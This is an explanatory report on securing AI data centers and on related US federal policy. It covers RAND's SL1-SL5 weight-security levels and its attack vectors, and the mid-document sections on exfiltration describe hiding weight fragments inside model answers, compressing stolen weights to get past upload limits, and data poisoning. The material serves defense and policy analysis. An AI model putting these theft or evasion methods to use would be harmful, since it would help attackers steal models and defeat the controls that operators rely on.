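# Security of data centers hosting AI systems and the federal bills that address it

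## What an AI data center holds and who is responsible for protecting it

An AI data center is a building or campus of servers with specialized chips, which companies use to train AI models or run them for users. Its operator has to stop people from copying or altering what the computers hold, above all the models, and keep the computers running through equipment faults, power cuts, cyberattacks and physical attacks. In the United States, private companies own most of these sites and make most of the decisions about protecting them. Researchers, the White House and Congress have taken up the subject since 2024, and most of the bills in Congress deal with only one of these two tasks.

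### Inside the facility

Accelerator chips do the computing. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once. They run hot for long stretches. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) describes a test in which eight advanced GPUs trained a large model for eight hours. The chips worked at 93% of capacity on average and together drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts. A big training run uses thousands of GPUs. No single chip can hold a large model, so engineers split the work across many, and a fast internal network carries intermediate results between them. Storage drives hold the training data and the saved files.

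Data centers have generally drawn their electricity from the local utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). They keep backup power supplies and diesel or gas generators on site for when the grid fails. At least half of the power goes to the computing equipment and most of the rest to cooling, which pushes chilled air through ducts or chilled water through pipes. The largest sites, called "hyperscale", demand more than 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American households use. The International Energy Agency estimates that a site of that size may also consume about 725,000 liters of water a day on the premises. Many chips slow themselves down when they overheat, so a cooling failure can cripple a hall of servers even if no one has tampered with them.

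The control systems that run cooling, power, fire suppression and door access are called operational technology. They are simpler than the servers and get less attention. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now at FTI Consulting, said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that an attacker who compromised these systems "could essentially shut down all those computers".

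Guards, technicians, electricians and construction crews need access to a data center, and many of them work for contractors. One contractor, Salute, serves 80% of the world's data center operators and supplies security staff and technology from the first stages of construction through daily operation. An attacker who compromised such a firm could reach many sites through it. In a 2026 survey by AFCOM, an association of data center professionals, more than half of respondents named human threats, internal or external, as the biggest security risk to their infrastructure.

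### What the computers hold

The most valuable thing in an AI data center is usually the file of model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Whoever copies the file can run the model without paying for the training. At one or two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

During training, the system periodically saves a copy of the model's weights so that the run can resume after a fault. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model, and one from late in the run may be nearly as good as the finished model. A site that trains models therefore has many versions of the weights to protect. Sites that only run finished models also hold the weights, so each additional site that serves users is another place where a thief might find them.

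Training data is the text, code, images and other material the model learns from. Some of it is public, and some the developer has licensed, bought or produced at great expense. User data is what customers send to the model and what it sends back, which may include medical questions, company documents and source code. American law covers user data much more extensively than weights.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

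Security specialists classify harms to computer systems, including AI data centers, by whether an attacker compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability.

*Theft* is a loss of confidentiality. An intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model and sends them out of the network, which is called exfiltration. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft, and no one can retrieve the copy.

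*Tampering* is a loss of integrity. Someone with access to the training data alters it so that the finished model misbehaves under conditions the attacker chose. The service keeps running as usual, and its users keep trusting it.

*Disruption* is a loss of availability, with or without an attacker. The cooling may fail and stop a training run, or a site may go offline and every product built on its models stops working. In October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, interrupted Venmo, Snapchat, Zoom, Delta Airlines and some banks. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told a House subcommittee that a simple misconfiguration caused the outage, which lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars.

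Measures against one harm can make another worse. A company that keeps a second copy of its weights at a distant site can restore service sooner, but it also gives thieves a second target. Cutting a site's outside connections at the first sign of an intruder protects the weights but interrupts service to customers. It therefore helps to ask which harm a standard or bill addresses. For example, the research organization RAND devised a scale for model weights, SL1 to SL5, that grades defenses against theft. A site could score well on it while depending on a single power line.

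### Who owns the sites and who uses them

In the simplest case, a company owns the building and the servers in it, and runs its own models there. The same management is then responsible for physical security, hardware and software, and outsiders have no reason to be inside.

Companies that share a site divide that responsibility. At a colocation center, the landlord runs the building, including its power, cooling and doors, and each tenant brings or rents equipment. In a cloud data center, the provider also owns the servers and lets many customers use them remotely, so customers are separated mostly by software. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) notes that landlords also lease whole facilities to the big cloud companies. Those companies may in turn rent the machines to an AI developer, so the developer's model weights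 can be on a second company's chips in a third company's building.

Leading AI developers normally rely on other companies for computing power. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of theirs this way, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud firm CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Developers inside larger companies rely more on hardware their own company owns, though they may share it or rent more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes Google's chips as split between its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside cloud customers, and Meta has signed deals to rent computing power on top of what it owns.

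Epoch AI estimates that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Cloud spending is also concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) gives Amazon 26% of the $168 billion that businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. These figures cover all rented computing, so they are a looser guide to AI than Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, entered the top ten for the first time, so the distinction between AI developers and cloud companies is becoming less clear. Concentration has a mixed effect on security, because a good decision at one of the five companies protects a large part of the world's AI hardware, but a flaw in a design that one of them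 uses everywhere affects all of its data centers.

Counts of U.S. data centers vary, partly because data centers range from a closet of servers to a campus, and some analysts count only whole buildings. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, found more than 3,000 data centers operating in February 2026 and more than 1,500 in development, including land that companies have only set aside. *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (Office of Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, 2026) puts the national total above 4,000 but gives no source. For Virginia alone, Seets and Radde count 398 operating sites, while an industry report that Axios' *Mapped* (2026) summarized a month earlier counts 663.

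These totals cover all data centers, most of which do little or no AI work. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, estimated in 2024 that AI accounted for 10% to 20% of data center energy use. That share has surely risen, but the number of AI data centers remains well below 3,000 on any reasonable definition. Two thirds of the planned sites are in rural areas, compared with 13% of existing ones, and will therefore be farther from large police and fire departments.

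Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, reported in December 2024 that the region had 13% of the world's reported data center capacity and 25% of the capacity in the Americas. Montgomery told the subcommittee that close to 70% of global internet traffic runs through data centers there, but this figure, which has circulated for years, is wrong. *Does 70% of the World's Internet Traffic Flow Through Virginia?* (Stronge, 2019) tested it against the records of TeleGeography, a firm that measures network capacity. Only 23% of the world's international internet capacity connected to the United States, and the Washington area accounted for about 9% of that share. The claim's origin is unclear. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, found local development officials and marketers repeating it, one of whom conceded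 that "it actually can't be proven".

### Contracts, standards and disclosure laws

Owners have largely decided for themselves how to secure these facilities. They choose the fences, cameras and biometric checkpoints, and protect the data mainly by encryption. The chief executive of Salute told Bloomberg Government, "We build the road," and added that the firm has no control over the traffic. As of April 2026, the Trump administration had given no sign that it wanted new security requirements specific to data centers.

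When the owner and user are different companies, they divide security duties by contract. *Key Cybersecurity, Privacy, and National Security Considerations for Data Centers in 2025* (2025), a guide from the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists what the parties have to settle. They must define "security incident", which can mean different things in two contracts at the same site, and agree how quickly the operator must tell the client about one and who informs regulators and the public. If personal data is involved, the contract also lets the client audit the operator every year and forbids the operator to combine one client's data with another's. A developer that rents servers can negotiate similar terms to protect its model weights. These contracts are seldom public, so outsiders usually cannot tell who would be responsible if a model were stolen.

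Much of the detail comes from voluntary standards. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside auditors certify companies against it. The Cybersecurity Framework, published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a set of practices that private companies may choose to adopt. A customer can make certification a condition of doing business, which makes a voluntary standard binding on the operator. Both standards were written for organizations of every kind, and neither sets a specific level of protection for model weights.

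The law applies mostly after a breach. More than 50 state breach-notification laws require companies to disclose certain losses of personal data. Some cover any unauthorized access, while others apply only if there is a risk of harm. Stealing a model's weights but no customer records would probably trigger none of these laws.

Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, public companies must also disclose a "material" cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, and the company has some leeway over when it makes that decision. The theft of a valuable model could well qualify, though disclosing the theft would not prevent it. The rules do not apply to developers without public investors.

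### Critical infrastructure and the agencies behind it

The federal government organizes its help to private operators around critical infrastructure. Congress defined the term in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, in what is now 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The executive branch has since divided critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, water and financial services.

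Each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors has a sector risk management agency, a federal agency that helps the sector's owners identify threats, assess risks and respond to incidents. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created in 2018 within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), coordinates this work across the sectors. DHS is the responsible agency, alone or jointly, for 10 of the sectors and has delegated the work for nine of them to CISA.

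Data centers are not a critical infrastructure sector of their own. They fall partly under the communications sector and partly under the information technology sector. CISA oversees both, but whether this arrangement is enough came into dispute in 2026. The practical stakes are limited because belonging to a sector does not by itself require a company to secure its facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the system relies on voluntary partnerships, in which agencies share warnings and offer free security services, and owners decide whether to take part.

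It also does not put a particular building on the government's list of priorities, which the government compiles separately and with uneven results. By 2006, a DHS database of important assets had grown to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress ordered a shorter, classified list the following year. In May 2021 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier, and some of its intended users told government auditors that it was of little use.

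In March 2025 DHS also ended the legal framework that had let companies and agencies in these partnerships discuss vulnerabilities in confidence. Montgomery, a sharp critic of that decision, testified that industry leaders then canceled meetings and withheld the findings of a cyber working group, and that by CISA's own assessment, 40% of positions in key mission areas were vacant. A CISA study of how data center failures could spread to sectors such as health care stopped during the partial government shutdown of spring 2026. But in September, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency was about to hire and was setting up a new structure for working with industry.

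The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) directs CISA to write a rule requiring covered companies to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026. It was still under review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. It is unclear which data center companies the rule will cover because the government has not released the final text, as the law firm Wiley Rein observed in October in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*.

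### How to read the status of a bill

News reports often describe what a bill "would do" without saying how close it is to becoming law. A bill is *introduced* when any one member of the House or Senate files it. It then goes to a committee, where most bills stay. It is *reported* when the committee approves it and sends it to the full chamber, and it has *passed* a chamber when that chamber votes for it. A bill binds no one until it is *enacted*, which requires both chambers to pass the same text and either the president to sign it or Congress to override a veto.

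Representative Suhas Subramanyam's Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act would direct DHS to write a strategy for defending communities around data centers. It was at the first of these stages when his office announced it in May 2026. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 (S. 1475) was at the same stage that month, having gone to committee in the Senate. That data center bill concerns electricity data and does not address security.

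Few bills on narrow technical subjects get their own floor time, so sponsors try to attach them to a larger bill that is sure to pass. The usual choice is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law, which Congress has completed every year for more than six decades. The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023, which covers the data centers that federal agencies use, became law this way as a title of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 (Public Law 118-31). This practice makes legislation harder to track, because a bill that looks stalled under its own number may already be in force as part of another. Conversely, negotiators can drop a provision that appears in only the House or Senate version of the NDAA when they merge the two.

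A bill also lapses if it is not enacted by the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, whatever stage it has reached. The current Congress, the 119th, ends on January 3, 2027. A sponsor who still wants a lapsed bill must reintroduce it in the next Congress under a new number.

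## 2024: How model weights and training data could be stolen or altered

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five co-authors published in May 2024. They wanted to give AI companies and policymakers a common way to discuss what it takes to keep a given kind of attacker from copying a model. The report covers only what a company itself can do against theft of its weights. It leaves out attacks that alter a model or take it offline, and measures that only governments could take.

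The paper is based on interviews with 32 people, including six government security specialists, eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats, and on a search of the public record for past attacks. It lists an attack method if someone had used it against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. The experts then estimated how likely various attackers were to succeed with each method, and revised the estimates over several rounds and at workshops. The paper also matches protective measures to attackers. In general, it assigns a measure to the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of success with the method that the measure blocks.

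The levels therefore rest on expert judgment, because no measured break-in rates were available. Most of the experts scored fewer than half of the methods, and where they disagreed, the authors chose a score roughly in the middle.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND calls these methods attack vectors and sorts 38 of them into nine categories. The cases in the table come from its appendix. Hardly any involved AI, but they show which methods have worked against large companies and governments.

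| Category | Vectors | A past case |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A fix had existed for more than two years. |
| Using other people's credentials | 4 | In 2012 hackers got into Dropbox with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn, which had suffered its own breach. |
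| Undermining the access control system | 4 | In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a firm that vouched for the identity of websites, issued false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. |
| Going around the main defenses | 3 | In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that opened more than anyone intended. |
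| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | In December 2022 someone slipped a malicious component into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a standard tool for building models. |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | Over 15 years, 17 families of malware used USB devices to get into networks with no internet connection. |
| Physical access | 7 | Robbers overpowered the guard at a Chicago data center and took servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. |
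| Supply chain | 3 | Thieves reached the financial data of 110 million Target customers through the retailer's heating and cooling contractor. |
| Human intelligence | 5 | A court sentenced a Motorola software engineer to four years in prison for stealing trade secrets before boarding a plane to China. |

The Target case is relevant to data centers because it began in the kind of building system that security teams tend to neglect. Physical attacks range from a stray USB stick to military seizure. Soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup. Two of the AI-specific vectors use a model's answers to copy it, without access to the file that stores its weights.

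Each category is a separate route to the weights, so securing one does not make up for neglecting another. A company with excellent passwords may still have left a checkpoint from an old training run on an unmonitored server.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attackers from OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for "operational capacity") by the resources they can put into a single operation. Each security level describes a system that should stop attackers of the grade with the same number.

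| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget | Who this usually is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| SL2 | OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| SL3 | OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, employees |
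| SL4 | OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

Employees fit awkwardly into this scheme because a disgruntled researcher may have no budget or hacking skills but already has access that a gang would spend months trying to get. *Securing AI Model Weights* groups employees with gangs because defending against either costs about the same. It estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of operations ever reach OC5.

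The experts scored each vector from 1 (at most a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Social engineering, or tricking employees into helping, scored 3 for amateurs and 5 for criminal gangs. Bribery scored 1 for lone hackers and 4 for gangs. Planting an agent among a company's job applicants scored 3 for OC4 states, 5 for OC5 states and 1 for everyone else. Finding a poorly guarded extra copy of sensitive data scored 2 even for an amateur and 5 for both grades of state attacker. Building a secret weakness into a widely used security product scored only 2 for the best-equipped states. RAND gives two different counts of the vectors that only states could manage, eight and about a dozen.

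Each score covers one step, and a theft usually takes several, so a score of 5 does not mean that the attacker has an 80% chance of getting the weights. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with SL1 defenses by the most capable attacker in each grade, so they overstate the danger to a company with stronger defenses.

On the other hand, many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of major state operations they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on publicly known attacks will miss them. States also reuse their tools. A flaw in a web browser might cost $500,000 to find or buy, but an agency that already has one can use it against another target for very little.

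### What each level requires

A company can meet most SL1 requirements by using a reputable cloud provider and following ordinary security practices. It encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, requires a second proof of identity at login and installs software updates within about two weeks.

At SL2 the company keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, and it looks for stray copies on its network. Staff log in with physical security keys, and outside specialists test the defenses by trying to break in. These measures rely on employees being honest, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

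Under SL3, authorized researchers must use the weights through software that returns results and makes copying difficult, rather than reading them directly. No more than 20 people may copy the weights file. Another 50 may work with it freely, but only on an isolated network in a room where nobody can bring in or take out a storage device. Two people must approve every change to sensitive code. Anyone walking to the servers from a public area must pass at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. Many existing workflows break these rules, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, because that software needs full access to the weights.

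At SL4, the company no longer relies on software to enforce the most important rules. The weights sit in a physically separate setup, where cables and specialized chips limit how much data can leave. The benchmark also calls for confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and isolated while hardware processes it, and for a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom should have first-hand experience with state hackers. According to the paper, standard cloud services probably could not meet these conditions. It rules out any cloud arrangement that does not give the developer's hardware at least a room of its own. Most leading developers rent their computing power, so whether they can reach SL4 depends on what a landlord or cloud company will agree to.

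SL5 requires the company to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, and at most 50 GB a month may leave that network in any form. A model kept there cannot serve customers, so RAND proposed serving them from a tamperproof device that could run the model but had no function for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device. SL5 also requires armed guards at the site and forbids anyone from working with the system alone. The defenses must include eight independent layers, each meant to hold even if all the others fail, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unattainable and expected that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since proposed a design.

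The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, and others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable. The framework is least certain at SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for a model that a foreign government badly wants.

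### One large file on many machines

The paper concentrates on weights partly because a thief gains so much from them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights contain the result of that spending, along with the data and engineering behind it. To run a stolen model, someone with the file needs only enough chips and a description of the model's architecture, which the file's structure may reveal.

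Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets. They form a single file of a terabyte or more, which takes time to send and which nobody can memorize, and few employees need to read it directly. The techniques for building models are much harder to protect because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and an employee can reveal them in a conversation at a conference. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the five levels to these techniques and listed 44 attack vectors. The techniques are also valuable to a thief, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A company whose techniques are stolen could therefore lose much of its lead even if its weights remain safe.

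A model's weights must be in readable form while it is in use, because the chips multiply the user's input by them to produce an answer. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how this exposes the weights to theft. When a service starts, the server copies the weights into the memory attached to its GPUs, where they stay unchanged for as long as the service runs. Common software arranges them in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. An intruder who captures the raw contents of that memory can use those patterns to work out where each layer begins, and then rebuild the model. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a neural network just by recording the traffic between a server's main processor and its GPU.

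During training, a model's weights change constantly and stay in a few closely managed clusters. Once the model goes into service, the developer copies the finished weights to many sites, often rented ones, where it controls the software but not the machines, the cables or the neighboring customers. Encrypting the stored file does not protect the weights from someone who can read the chips' memory. According to Jain and colleagues, even confidential computing on current GPUs leaves the weights unencrypted in that memory and relies on blocking access to it. They propose scattering the weights across the memory in shuffled order, which makes raw captures much harder to interpret, but they concede that this fails against an intruder who controls the server's operating system.

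### How long a copy would take

The size of the file gives defenders time. For illustration, a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 1 TB.

| Rate at which data leaves | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second, a fast network link | 13 minutes |
| 4 megabytes per second, the ordinary answers of a busy service | About 3 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | About 116 days |

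Over the fast link, the theft would be finished before anyone could respond, but at 100 kilobytes per second it would take almost four months, giving the security team that long to notice.

The middle row is the difficult case for defenders. A service that sends its users 4 MB of answers per second must allow at least that much data out. An intruder who controls its servers could disguise pieces of the file as answers, send them at the same rate, and finish in about three days. Total traffic might look normal if the disguised pieces replaced real answers. If the pieces had to pass as readable text, the theft would take longer because only part of each answer could carry stolen data.

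### What upload limits can and cannot do

An upload limit caps the total amount of data that may leave a site, whatever the data is. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 GB over the network, no matter how they got in. Most defenses work only against methods that someone has foreseen, but an upload limit also works against an employee with a valid password or a state that exploits a secret software flaw. It does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or from tampering, since tampering does not require any data to leave.

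An upload limit low enough to matter also starts to hurt legitimate users. For SL4, RAND suggested limiting the data that leaves a protected setup each year to about 5% of the size of the weights, but noted that the right figure needed more research. For the 1 TB model, 5% is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second, which is a few hundred words of text per second. The service in the example sends 2,500 times as much. It could divide its traffic among 2,500 setups with a separate limit on each, but an intruder who controlled all of them could take a different piece of the file from each and again finish in three days. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about upload limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for normal use.

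A limit also has to allow for a thief who copies less than the full file. The thief can round each weight to four bits and still have a model that works reasonably well, or take only part of a model that consists of semi-independent sections. RAND therefore advised companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. One of its suggestions for SL3 gives up to 50 researchers 1 GB of output a month each. If all 50 conspired, or an intruder took over all their accounts, copying 1 TB would take 20 months, but copying a tenth of that would take only two.

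Later research suggests that even a tenth may be too high an estimate. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, observed that companies need compressed models to run fast, whereas a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore. They shrank a model of 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, which they count as 16-fold compression, and then repaired the damage with further training on one billion tokens (word fragments), about 0.01% of the original training data. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by 1.6%. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the knowledge must have survived compression.

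The authors also give a formula for the number of days a theft takes:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model, and c is the fraction of it that remains after compression. E is the amount of data that the service sends to one user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has the same chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

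Suppose the thief in the example can move 100 kilobytes per second in total and p is 1%. Transferring the uncompressed file takes 116 days, and the thief has a 31% chance of finishing undetected. The example already assumes only eight bits per parameter, so compressing the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter shrinks the file about sevenfold, to 144 GB. The theft then takes 17 days and has an 85% chance of success.

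The evidence for the largest models is weaker. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they infer this from how closely they could reconstruct its weights and did not test a restored model. Their formula also assumes that part of a file is worth far less than the whole and that the daily chance of detection is constant.

If a limit on outgoing data cannot be set low enough to prevent theft, the company can check what the data contains. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one using computer-generated random numbers. Anyone who runs the same model with the same input and the same random numbers should get almost exactly the same answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a separate, isolated server recompute the answers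 and flag tokens that the model would hardly have chosen. Legitimate answers also vary slightly, because chips round numbers differently from one run to the next, and a thief can hide a little data in that variation. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the thief to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one, according to the paper.

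In the example, 0.5% of 4 MB per second is 20 kilobytes per second. At that rate, stealing the full file would take 19 months, by which time the model might be out of date, but stealing the 144 GB version would take less than three months. The checking server also needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has to defend that machine too. The method covers only the channel that carries answers, so a company still has to close off the others.

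*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes another approach, in which a site compresses its answers before sending them. Ordinary text compresses very well and weights generally do not, so the site can set a tighter limit on outgoing data without cutting off its users. In a stricter version, a weaker model would write all the text that users see, and the most capable model would only answer the weaker model's questions, in a few bits each.

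Brown and colleagues also tested defenses within the model, such as making the weights harder to compress. They found a forensic watermark the most promising because it is inexpensive and reasonably hard to remove. The owner hides a pattern in the weights and can later use it to recognize a stolen copy. This could help establish where a leak began, but the thief would still have the model.

### Training data: theft and poisoning

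Training data takes up more space than the weights. RAND noted a rumor that GPT-4's training data exceeded 10 TB. At 100 kilobytes per second, 10 TB would take more than three years to copy, although text compresses well and a thief might want only a small part.

More people have copies of the training data than of the model weights. Much of the data comes from public websites, where a thief could also collect it, or from commercial suppliers, who can sell it to others. The parts worth stealing are any records of what users typed and the data that the developer made or bought exclusively, such as expert-written examples. These may be small enough to copy quickly, even under an upload limit designed to stop the theft of a terabyte of weights.

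A thief also gains less from data than from weights. Turning data into a model takes chips, engineers and a training run that may cost many millions of dollars, whereas stolen weights can be used as soon as someone loads them. Good data may still save a lot of time for a rival developer that already has the chips and engineers. The theft immediately harms people whose conversations are in the data, whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

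Poisoning is tampering with the training data. Unlike a thief, a poisoner doesn't have to read the data or get it out, and the inserted material may be a tiny fraction of the whole. The poisoner may not need to enter the data center. If the developer collects text from the web, the attacker can publish poisoned text there and wait for the developer to collect it. The attacker can also work through a supplier or the contractors who label the data. Guards, encryption and upload limits at the data center don't protect against these outside attacks.

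The owner cannot undo a theft. After poisoning, if anyone notices it, the owner can in principle remove the bad data and train again, but that may mean paying for the training run a second time. A digital fingerprint of the dataset, taken when the developer collects it, will reveal any later change but not poison that was already there.

An attacker can also alter a finished model by overwriting the weights file, or take control of a server and change the answers it sends. Fingerprints work well against overwriting, because the file should never change while the model is in service. At SL3, RAND recommends a similar check, in which the company regularly compares the software that protects the weights with a trusted reference copy. The method of Rinberg and colleagues would help with altered answers, since it flags any answer that the real model would not have given. RAND left poisoning out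 of its 38 vectors because it is rarely part of a plan to steal weights, so meeting a given SL does not show that a company's training data is clean.

### The record of known cases

By mid-2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and possibly a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. Meta's Llama appeared online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed the leak of one of its models. Neither leak involved a break-in at a data center. Both companies had already shared their models, Meta with approved researchers and Mistral with an early customer.

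Attackers have also broken into AI systems, though there is no public sign that they took a leading model. In March 2024 the security firm Oligo described a campaign against Ray, software that many leading AI companies use. Flaws in Ray let the attackers compromise models, reach sensitive data and use the victims' computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

The public record is probably incomplete. An owner may not notice that someone has copied a file, and RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers, such as states, go undiscovered for years. A company that discovers a theft might keep it secret, since disclosure laws may not cover it.

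## 2025: Executive orders and the first security law

RAND's recommendations were not binding, and an existing federal law on data center security covered only the centers that government agencies use. In 2025 the government began to set security terms for private companies too. It first made them a condition of leasing federal land, but a new president dropped that condition within months. The government then made them a condition of selling AI to the military.

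### Rules for the government's own data centers

The Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023 replaced a program that had pushed agencies to close and merge data centers. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 118-15* gives the new priorities as "optimization, security, and resilience". The Act left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued them in a memorandum on January 14, 2025. *Implementation Guidance for the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* (Martorana, 2025) gave the large agencies a year to make the sites they run themselves comply. Sites that contractors run for them had until the next contract renewal, if that came later.

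Most of the memorandum concerns keeping sites running. An agency must decide how long and how often it can tolerate an outage of each system in a data center. It then sets the site's minimum availability, which is the percentage of the year that the site must be up. A site held to 99.9% could be down for just under nine hours a year, planned maintenance included. The agency must also identify what might interrupt service, from storms to failed equipment, and take practical steps against it, such as adding a second power line. The memorandum mostly refers agencies to existing federal information security law for protecting data. It requires a risk assessment of the buildings under the rules of the Interagency Security Committee, which sets physical security standards for federal facilities.

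The memorandum covers colocation sites if an agency is one of the tenants. It generally does not cover a commercial cloud service with many kinds of customers, because OMB presumed that an agency could not feasibly impose such rules on it. The memorandum therefore rarely applies to the big cloud companies. Compliance was uneven even where the rules applied. In the CIO Council's *FDCEA Compliance Report* (2025), DHS stated that some of its commercial colocation sites might not fully meet the physical security requirements.

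The CIO Council's *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act* gives September 30, 2026, as the expiry date for both the Act's provisions and the memorandum. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *US Government Reportedly Allowing Federal Data Center Rules to Expire* cited a Wired report that the government had no clear plan to renew or replace them. Seven weeks after the expiry date, GAO, Congress's audit office, published *Federal Data Centers*, whose subtitle says Congress "has an opportunity" to improve how agencies acquire and operate these sites.

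### Order 14141: security as a condition of a lease

On the day OMB issued its memorandum, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which offered AI companies federal land for "frontier AI data centers". The order defined these as data centers capable of training a model that roughly matches or surpasses the best of its time. The Defense and Energy departments were each to find at least three suitable sites if possible, hold a competition, and lease the land to the winners. The companies would pay for everything and aim to have the data centers fully running by the end of 2027.

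*Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) set security requirements that applied well before construction. Applicants had to submit a plan that covered, among other things, who and what could enter the site, and the departments had to consider security when they compared bids. The lease would then require the company to follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These standards had to protect everything developed, used or stored at the site, explicitly including model weights. Companies also had to disclose who was financing the site and the models on it, and the departments could have investors or partners excluded on national security grounds.

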